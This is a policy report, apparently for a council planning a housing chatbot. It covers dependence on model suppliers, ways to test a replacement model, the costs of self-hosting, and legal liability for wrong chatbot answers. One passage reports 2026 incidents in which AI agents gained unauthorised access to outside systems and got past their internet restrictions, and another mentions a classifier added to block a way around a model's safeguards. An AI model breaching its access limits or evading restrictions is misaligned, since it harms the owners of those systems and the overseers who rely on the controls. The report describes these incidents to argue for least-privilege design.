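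An organisation that pays for a workplace edition of a chatbot can control some settings. For example, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets customers turn on some older models for a limited period. But these settings depend on the supplier's software. OpenAI's incident report *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* describes a permissions error in October 2025 that removed features from some workplaces for more than two hours. According to the report's title, other features that administrators had switched off came on. When a ChatGPT model went missing for some users at the University of Colorado in September 2026, the university OIT's *Service Issue Reported* (2026) suggested other models and said that the IT office had contacted the supplier.

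An assistant built on a rented model can fail when the supplier's service fails. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update at OpenAI caused errors for some users of both ChatGPT and the API, in two periods of 51 and 34 minutes. A housing assistant that relied on that API could have failed at the same time as the public chatbot. The council's website should therefore show the housing office's phone number whenever the model doesn't respond.

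### Retirement with notice

Suppliers retire most models on a published date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available API model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Specialised variants get at least three months, and preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and gave exactly six months' notice that it would shut the model down on 11 December 2026. A council that spent a few months testing GPT-5 before putting it into service would have had about a year of use from the model's 16-month life.

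OpenAI doesn't always keep to six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list of retirements doesn't explain the shorter period. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". The council should ask for a notice period in its contract, because a supplier can change a policy on its website more easily than a contract.

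An organisation that rents a model through a cloud company has to follow that company's retirement dates rather than the developer's. In early 2026 Patel (2026), who wanted to switch models before a live service went down, asked on Microsoft's support site whether OpenAI's retirement notices also applied to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The answer was that ChatGPT's date of 13 February did not apply and that the Azure date was 31 March. But Microsoft planned to start upgrading some GPT-4o installations automatically on 9 March, according to Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. A customer who had noted only the final date might have had a different model answering questions three weeks earlier than expected.

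Suppliers also withdraw services around the model. OpenAI is due to close its store for reusable instructions and its dashboard for running tests on 30 November 2026. From 6 January 2027 customers will no longer be able to start fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, and models they have already fine-tuned will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. The council should keep its instructions and test questions in its own files so that it can still use them if it changes supplier.

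Retrieval can also break when a supplier withdraws an embedding model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down its first generation of embedding models in January 2024. Vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, so a council that relied on one of these models has to recompute the vector of every passage and test its search again, even if the model that writes the answers stays the same.

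### A model suspended within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic told customers that it had to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, told them in its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when Fable 5 would return.

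The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to bring it back to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. An organisation that used the model through Amazon, as GDS does with its Claude models, would probably have waited longer.

The suspension did limited damage because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. A council that tests new models before using them could hardly have come to depend on Fable 5 in that time. A year later, the same directive could have stopped many assistants at once, and British ones would have been at particular risk because the order was aimed at foreigners.

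Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks a particular way around the model's safeguards, and it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. The service now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Few housing questions look like programming, but any customer who had tested Fable 5 in June needed to test it again in July. Anthropic also keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks, so a council that has promised residents a shorter period can't adopt the model without changing its promise.

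### Disputes that reach other customers

A supplier can also become unavailable because of a dispute that doesn't involve most of its customers. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to PBS, Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and talks had broken down. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months to do so. NASA understood that it also had six months.

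FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes how the effect on each agency depended on what it had built. About 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products, and a spokesman said they had moved to alternatives easily. StateChat, the State Department's internal assistant, already worked with several models, and a source who knew the system thought the design had been vindicated by the order. Two NASA chatbots were listed as using Claude, with no obvious replacement for either. The health department switched off its staff's access to Claude, then asked its divisions to identify which other systems depended on it before changing any of them.

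StateChat stayed available after its model was replaced, but its data became less current. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the end date of the assistant's data from June 2025 back to May 2024. Staff could no longer rely on the model to know about the year in between unless they supplied a document. Those who had built their own small assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4.1 for shutdown in January 2027, so if StateChat still depends on it, the department faces a second replacement within a year.

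Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* argues that the military can swap one model for another in minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. They have learned which requests the old model handles well and which of its answers to check, and some of that knowledge won't apply to the new model.

Some agencies may not have known that they depended on Anthropic. FedScoop found mentions of Claude or Anthropic in about half of the 20 agency AI inventories it reviewed, and considered this an undercount because many entries don't name the model. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a security product from Andesite AI, which got the model from Amazon. Agencies could also lose access through a shared service. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, notes that the government's purchasing agency removed Anthropic from USAi.gov,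 its AI platform for agencies. The council should ask every software supplier which models its products use.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's other companies had broken contracts. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthens Codex, OpenAI's rival to Cursor.

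Cursor's customers had 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but Cursor would get none of OpenAI's new models during that time. IDC points out that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they have their own API accounts. Likewise, if a contractor builds the housing assistant, the council should hold the account with the model's supplier in its own name, so that a sale of the contractor doesn't cut off the model.

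Self-hosting would have kept an assistant running despite OpenAI's decision, because a supplier can't recall weights that a customer has already downloaded. It offers less protection against government orders, since a US agency told to stop using a model would have to obey wherever the model ran.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Agents with broad tools reached outside systems in 2026, including an Australian Medicare portal. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

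In September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The report doesn't mention any effect on customers. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model that can operate a computer, to paying ChatGPT users and through the API (*ملاحظات الإصدار*, the Arabic edition of OpenAI's release notes). This doesn't show that the September pause had ended, since Terra may not count as one of the most capable models. Customers whose assistants need tools should still plan for the possibility that the supplier will keep a model available but turn its tools off.

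The incidents are good evidence that restrictions on an agent can fail even at companies with large security teams. They support giving agents least privilege and testing each restriction by trying to get past it. They are much less relevant to the housing assistant in its original form. Most of the disclosed cases involved very capable models in training or tests, with tools for running code and reaching other computers. The housing assistant can only search published documents, so it cannot enter a Medicare portal.

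### Replacing a model step by step

A newer version can be worse at a particular task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. Software that ran this output directly would have failed, even if the code itself was no worse.

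Those models were retired long ago, but suppliers still change behaviour under an unchanged name. The Decoder reported that in 2026 OpenAI revised the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and removed Canvas, a side panel for editing text. On OpenAI's forum, developers have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it offers "a genuine behavioral replacement", and others have reported that a voice model got worse in languages other than English. These complaints don't measure how often a replacement causes trouble.

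If the council receives six months' notice, it should first record everything that affects an answer, including the model version, instructions, documents and search settings. It should then run its 500 test questions through the old and new versions on the same day, changing nothing but the model. Housing officers should mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. OpenAI also advises customers to compare speed and cost before they switch.

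Both versions score 90%, but a comparison question by question gives this result:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Sixty answers have switched between right and wrong, but a manager who saw only the totals would think nothing had changed. If the test questions represent real use, 2,400 of the council's 40,000 questions a year (6%) would get a wrong answer where the old version gave a right one. If a resident asked before the change and then told a neighbour to do the same, the neighbour could get bad advice as a result.

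The equal totals don't prove that the versions are equally accurate either. When two versions have equal totals on the same *n* questions, but *b* answers get worse and *c* get better, the standard error of the difference is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. Here it is √60/500, or 1.5 percentage points, so the true difference could be about three points in either direction.

Some of the 60 changes may be due to chance, and the council can check this by running the old version twice. If 20 answers differ between those two runs, the new model probably caused only about 40 of the 60 changes.

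The officers then read the 30 answers that got worse. Perhaps 12 of them omit an exception that appears in a second passage, and a clearer instruction might fix that. If four others give the wrong advice to families with nowhere to sleep that night, the council should delay the release until it has fixed those answers, whatever the overall score. It needs new test questions after any correction.

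The council can use the new version in one conversation in twenty at first, and watch for complaints and for residents who repeat a question. If something goes wrong, it can move everyone back to the old version. This works only while the supplier still offers the old version, so the council should start at least a month before the shutdown date.

This takes time that the Fable 5 suspension didn't allow. Marking 1,000 answers at three minutes each takes 50 hours. To prepare for a sudden withdrawal, the council could run the same tests on a second supplier's model in advance and repeat them whenever either model changes. This would cost more, but the council could then switch within the hour to a model whose weaknesses it already knows.

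### What it costs to host a model

If the council had its own copy of a model, it would never receive a retirement notice and could schedule each replacement for a quiet month. It would also have to do the work that the supplier's price now covers.

Somebody has to install security updates for the operating system and the software that runs the model, because a flaw in either could expose residents' questions. An update can also change the answers slightly, so the council should rerun at least part of its test set each time. The machine will sometimes break, and if the only technician who understands it is on holiday, the assistant will stay down until they return. If a technician costs £50,000 a year and spends one day a week on the hosted model, that work costs £10,000 a year, excluding hardware, compared with the £800 a year estimated earlier for a rented frontier model.

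The council would also have to evaluate safety more thoroughly. A supplier that learns of a new way to trick its model can add a classifier for all its customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody will do this for the council's copy unless the council pays for it. Attackers can download the same weights and test attacks on them in private.

StateChat lost about a year of background knowledge when it changed models, and a self-hosted model's knowledge also becomes more out of date every month. Retrieval can supply the current housing rules, but the model may not recognise the name of a new benefit in a resident's question. The model also keeps its existing errors. In the Open Data Institute's tests without search, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide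 unreliable answers about public services*. A council that hosted this model could correct such an error by adding the right document or instruction, but someone would have to notice it first.

For most councils these costs are hard to justify at 40,000 questions a year. Renting an openly available model from a hosting company costs less and gives a council some of the same independence. If that company raised its price or closed, the council could move the same model to another host. It would still need to rerun its tests, since hosts can run a model with different settings, but far fewer answers should change than if it switched to a different model.

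## Who answers when an assistant is wrong

The council's assistant will sometimes give a resident wrong advice, whether the council rents its model or hosts one, and someone will then have to explain the mistake and correct it. In the few disputes that have reached a judge, operators have blamed the chatbot, the developer or the customer who didn't check, usually without success.

### A refund from Air Canada

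Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date, but the reply linked to a page stating that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

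In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and had cost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that it hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its site against another.

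He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $670.88, based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision, but two of the sums are wrong by $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

The airline also lacked evidence. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, whereas Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation.

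The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the provincial court, but other judges don't have to follow it. The tribunal works informally, mostly from written submissions, and can accept evidence that a court might exclude. Within a week of the decision, the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar disputes. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* also doubted that a small-claims body would set lasting rules on companies' liability for AI.

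### A clinic's chatbot and Google's summaries

A more senior court reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. When someone asked whether its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had the qualification. In further answers, it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm and has published the judgment.

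This chatbot resembled the housing assistant. The company said a contractor had built it to work only from the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, none of which contained the false claim. The company also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or a missing safeguard had caused the answers.

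The judges accepted that outsiders can't follow how such a system reaches an answer, but they still treated the chatbot as a tool under the company's control. Their main evidence was how easily the company had repaired it. After the complaint, the company had the chatbot switched off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter to keep that word out of replies. The judges reasoned that the company could have done this before launch, since patients were obviously likely to ask about qualifications. They left open whether an operator is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

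This reasoning makes a purpose-built assistant's main advantage also a legal burden, because an organisation that can easily correct its assistant will struggle to argue that a foreseeable mistake was beyond its control. Before launch, the council should therefore test the assistant on the questions residents are most likely to ask and those where a mistake would harm them most.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. Switching the chatbot off hadn't been enough to avoid the order, because the company refused to sign a binding promise. The association didn't have to show that any patient had lost money, so the ruling doesn't settle when a customer can claim damages. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel suggests that the same principle could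 extend to data protection and contract law. Klingebiel also notes that the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the judgment wasn't yet final.

Later that month, a Munich regional court applied similar reasoning to a general-purpose product. Google's search box had suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, and that search had produced an AI Overview above the results. The summary began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about another business, didn't mention the publisher.

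LG München I (2026) held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it went beyond the linked pages and only Google could influence the system that wrote it. The publisher had reported the mistake, but Google hadn't checked the summary against its sources. The court largely granted an interim injunction, which stops the claims but awards no damages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcomed the result in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). The ruling weakens the claim that only a purpose-built assistant has an operator who can be held accountable.

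### Where operators have fared better

In January 2026, a Chinese user of a public AI app lost a lawsuit against its developer. He had asked the app about a university in June 2025, and it gave him a false campus address. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone.

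The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise on a company's behalf. It also classed the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault, and a wrong answer alone didn't prove that. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that Chinese providers have defended themselves against such claims by pointing to repeated warnings, working complaint procedures and safeguards such as retrieval. Neither side appealed, so this judgment is final, unlike the one from Hamm.

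The different laws explain part of the contrast, and the subject of the answers may explain some of it too. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rules and Aesthetify's misdescribed its own doctors, subjects on which customers expect those companies to be right, whereas the Chinese app was wrong about another organisation's campus. If the subject does matter, a council would bear more responsibility for its assistant's answers about its own waiting list than a chatbot company would for the same answers.

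American law is less settled. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that the claimant was partly to blame.

Some companies pay without a ruling. The Drive reports that a BMW dealership in Canada honoured its chatbot's mistaken offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for a customer's car after CBC News contacted the dealership. The chatbot had confused what the customer owed with what the dealership was willing to pay. Customers who don't get press coverage may have to go to a tribunal.

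### An officer's email and the council's website

Suppose a man who works in the district but lives outside it asks whether he may join the waiting list. A housing officer might put his question to a public chatbot and copy its wrong answer into an email, or the council's assistant might give him the same wrong answer directly.

In both versions, his complaint is against the council. English employers generally answer for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, and copying a sentence from a chatbot doesn't change that. But he isn't buying anything, so consumer law may help him less than it would an airline passenger. He would probably start with the council's complaints procedure and then go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend a payment or a fresh decision but can't enforce either.

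The council's position behind the scenes differs more.

| | Officer uses a public chatbot | Resident uses the council's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the conversation | The officer and the chatbot company | The council |
| Who can correct the answer for the next person | The chatbot company | The council |
| From whom the council might recover its losses | The officer or the chatbot company | The contractor or the model's supplier |

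The council is unlikely to recover much in either case. English law allows an employer to claim against a negligent employee, but employers rarely do so. The council would also find it hard to justify disciplining the officer if it had given her no approved tool or training. Suppliers usually limit what they will pay and state in their terms that answers may be wrong. If the limit is one year's fees, the council could recover only about £800 at the prices assumed earlier, however much the mistake cost. If the officer used a free personal account, the council may have no contract with the supplier at all.

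With its own assistant, the council can at least negotiate terms in advance that require the contractor to keep records, correct faults within a fixed time and pay for errors in its own work. The resident doesn't need to know about these terms. In the Hamm case, the company had to answer for the contractor that set up its chatbot.

If the man had asked ChatGPT himself, the council would normally have owed him nothing for the bad answer. By launching an assistant, the council accepts responsibility for mistakes that would otherwise be the chatbot company's problem or, quite often, only the resident's. This added responsibility is a burden on the council but helps residents who are given wrong answers.

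### Provider and deployer under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives organisations different duties according to their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The Act wouldn't normally apply to an English council that serves only its own district, but it would apply to an Irish one.

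If the Irish council gives its staff ChatGPT, it is a deployer. If it pays a contractor to build a housing assistant and launches the assistant under its own name, it is also a provider, even though none of its employees wrote any code. The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. LG München I treated Google as a provider in the Act's sense because Google offered the AI that wrote the summaries.

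The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. Its preamble gives housing assistance as an example. An assistant that only explains the waiting list wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that assessed applications probably would.

An organisation takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The council could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system by buying a general assistant and using it to judge applications, even without changing the model. The Act is less explicit about a customer who only renames a finished product that isn't high-risk.

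Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which can make an organisation the provider of the modified model. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally treats an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model this way only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 10,000 old emails would take a tiny fraction of that. It could still count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, so the council would have to consider both tests.

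Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them on 27 July.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
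| High-risk systems in areas such as public benefits and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

The main duty now in force for an ordinary housing assistant is to make clear to residents that they are dealing with an AI system. Klingebiel dates this duty to 2 August 2026. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will also need a risk management process, technical documentation and automatic logs. Deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the system. A council that had built its own assistant for judging applications would have both sets of duties, and applicants could also ask the council to explain the system's part in a decision.

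The Act does little for someone who has already lost money. As LG München I pointed out, the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority but leaves other claims to existing law.

### Who controls the data

Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. DSIT is the controller in the October 2025 privacy notice for the iPhone test of GOV.UK Chat. Amazon hosts the system and Google provides the analytics, so both are processors. Anthropic isn't a processor, because according to the notice it receives no data.

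These roles let a user ask for a copy of her data, have mistakes corrected, and complain to the department's data protection officer or to the Information Commissioner, the UK's regulator. Outsiders can also check the notice, which contains errors. In one place it describes all the data as held on systems that GDS controls and Amazon runs, but it also lists data sent to Google. For one use of data, it gives "a public task" as the legal basis but cites the paragraph of the law on legitimate interests, which is a separate basis.

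When a housing officer pastes a resident's letter into her personal ChatGPT account, the council is still responsible for the resident's data. But it has no agreement about what the chatbot company may do with the letter, and the resident has no way of knowing where it went.

How long an operator keeps its logs also matters. DSIT keeps conversations on its servers for 12 months, even if the user clears them from her phone. In the public version, according to Which?, the user's own history lasts 90 days. Suppose a landlord asked GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 about tax on that year's rent. Her return isn't due until 31 January 2028, and the department will have deleted the conversation by then. Longer storage would help her prove what the assistant told her, but it would also leave everyone's questions exposed for longer. Her best protection is to take a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

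### What Redbox's public record leaves out

UK government departments publish algorithmic transparency records, standard forms that describe the AI and other automated tools they use. DSIT's *Redbox*, published in April 2025, covers an assistant for civil servants that the government has since closed. It lists the head of AI engineering as the senior responsible owner and gives a contact address, so a journalist or member of parliament knows whom to ask. Because the record identifies the owner by role rather than by name, the duty passes to whoever takes the job next.

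A stated purpose gives outsiders a standard for judging the tool. The Redbox record says that the assistant isn't a search engine, and lists the risk that staff will use it as one and get less reliable answers. But its purpose is otherwise to let civil servants use the models "as they see fit", which is so broad that hardly any use could breach it. The housing assistant's purpose would be more useful. If the council has said publicly that the assistant explains the district's housing rules, anyone can see that a wrong answer about the waiting list is a failure at its main job.

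The record has several gaps:

- It answers "No" to the question about external suppliers, though it lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and runs on Amazon's cloud. The team may have understood the question to be about who built the software.
- It reports that Redbox passed the team's own testing, but gives no tests, scores or failure rates.
- Users had to check the answers themselves, while the training programme for them was still in development.
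- The only entry under appeals is a five-star rating for civil servants. A member of the public who received a wrong letter drafted with Redbox wouldn't find a way to challenge it there.

According to DSIT, Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days, and even administrators couldn't read it. That protects confidential papers, but it would also stop the team from reconstructing how a mistake had happened. Yet the team reviewed the ratings every month and scrutinised the responses. DSIT doesn't explain how the team could scrutinise responses while users' entries remained unreadable.

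The form is useful mainly because it shows these gaps. A council could fill in the same form for its housing assistant and add its test results, the name of the model's supplier and an address for residents' complaints.

### Responsibility without an explanation

If an assistant has a named owner and good logs, the organisation can explain much of what it did. But even if the organisation hosts the model itself, it probably can't explain why the model misread a passage that retrieval had correctly supplied.

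The Hamm judgment shows that a court can hold an operator responsible without an explanation of what caused the error. This is good for customers, who would otherwise lose whenever the technology was too obscure to explain. But an operator that doesn't know the cause may have to choose a crude fix. Aesthetify's website, for example, had also advertised doctors who really were specialists, and a filter that blocked the word "specialist" would presumably have prevented the chatbot from describing them correctly.

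Public bodies face a further difficulty because they often have to give reasons for their decisions. An English council that refuses someone help with homelessness must explain its decision in writing, and saying that a model produced the answer doesn't explain it. The council can use the assistant to find the relevant rule, but an officer should apply the rule and write the explanation.

### Warnings that leave the checking to users

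Most operators warn users that AI can make mistakes and ask them to check its answers. Judges have been sceptical when operators relied on these warnings in court. The Hamm court found no general rule that consumers know they must check a chatbot's answers. It thought many people trust a computer more than a person, and suspected that Aesthetify wouldn't have installed a chatbot if the company expected customers to distrust it. According to LG München I, AI summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

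Warnings may still help protect a provider from liability. The Munich court noted that the summaries contained no sign that they might be unreliable, and the Hangzhou court gave weight to the provider's warnings. A German court might rule differently if a clear warning appeared beside each answer, though the argument about usefulness would still apply.

Users of GOV.UK Chat bear most of the risk when it is wrong. Which? explains that someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the correct tax and may have to pay a penalty. The tax authority, HMRC, may be bound by its own bad advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether they would end up worse off. Because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official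 guidance, Which? thinks a user is unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming the assistant.

GOV.UK Chat has an identifiable operator, a data controller and a year of logs, but a parent who loses money after a wrong answer about childcare may still have no remedy. Running an assistant in-house makes it easier to find out who was responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't oblige the organisation to put the mistake right, and the organisation may use its warnings to avoid doing so. Those warnings aren't fully effective either, since about one in five people in GDS's research didn't understand that an answer could be wrong.

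The council could ask residents to check only what they can reasonably check, such as whether an answer matches a rule displayed beside it. They can't be expected to notice an exception in a document they have never seen. For answers about deadlines and eligibility, the assistant could offer written confirmation from an officer.

The council could also promise to correct the consequences of its assistant's mistakes. If a resident applied late because the assistant gave her the wrong date, the council could treat her application as though it had arrived on the day of the conversation. If one in a hundred of the 3,500 inaccurate answers a year estimated earlier made someone lose a place or a payment, officers would have 35 cases a year to review. They would need to consider each one individually, because moving one family back up the waiting list moves others down.
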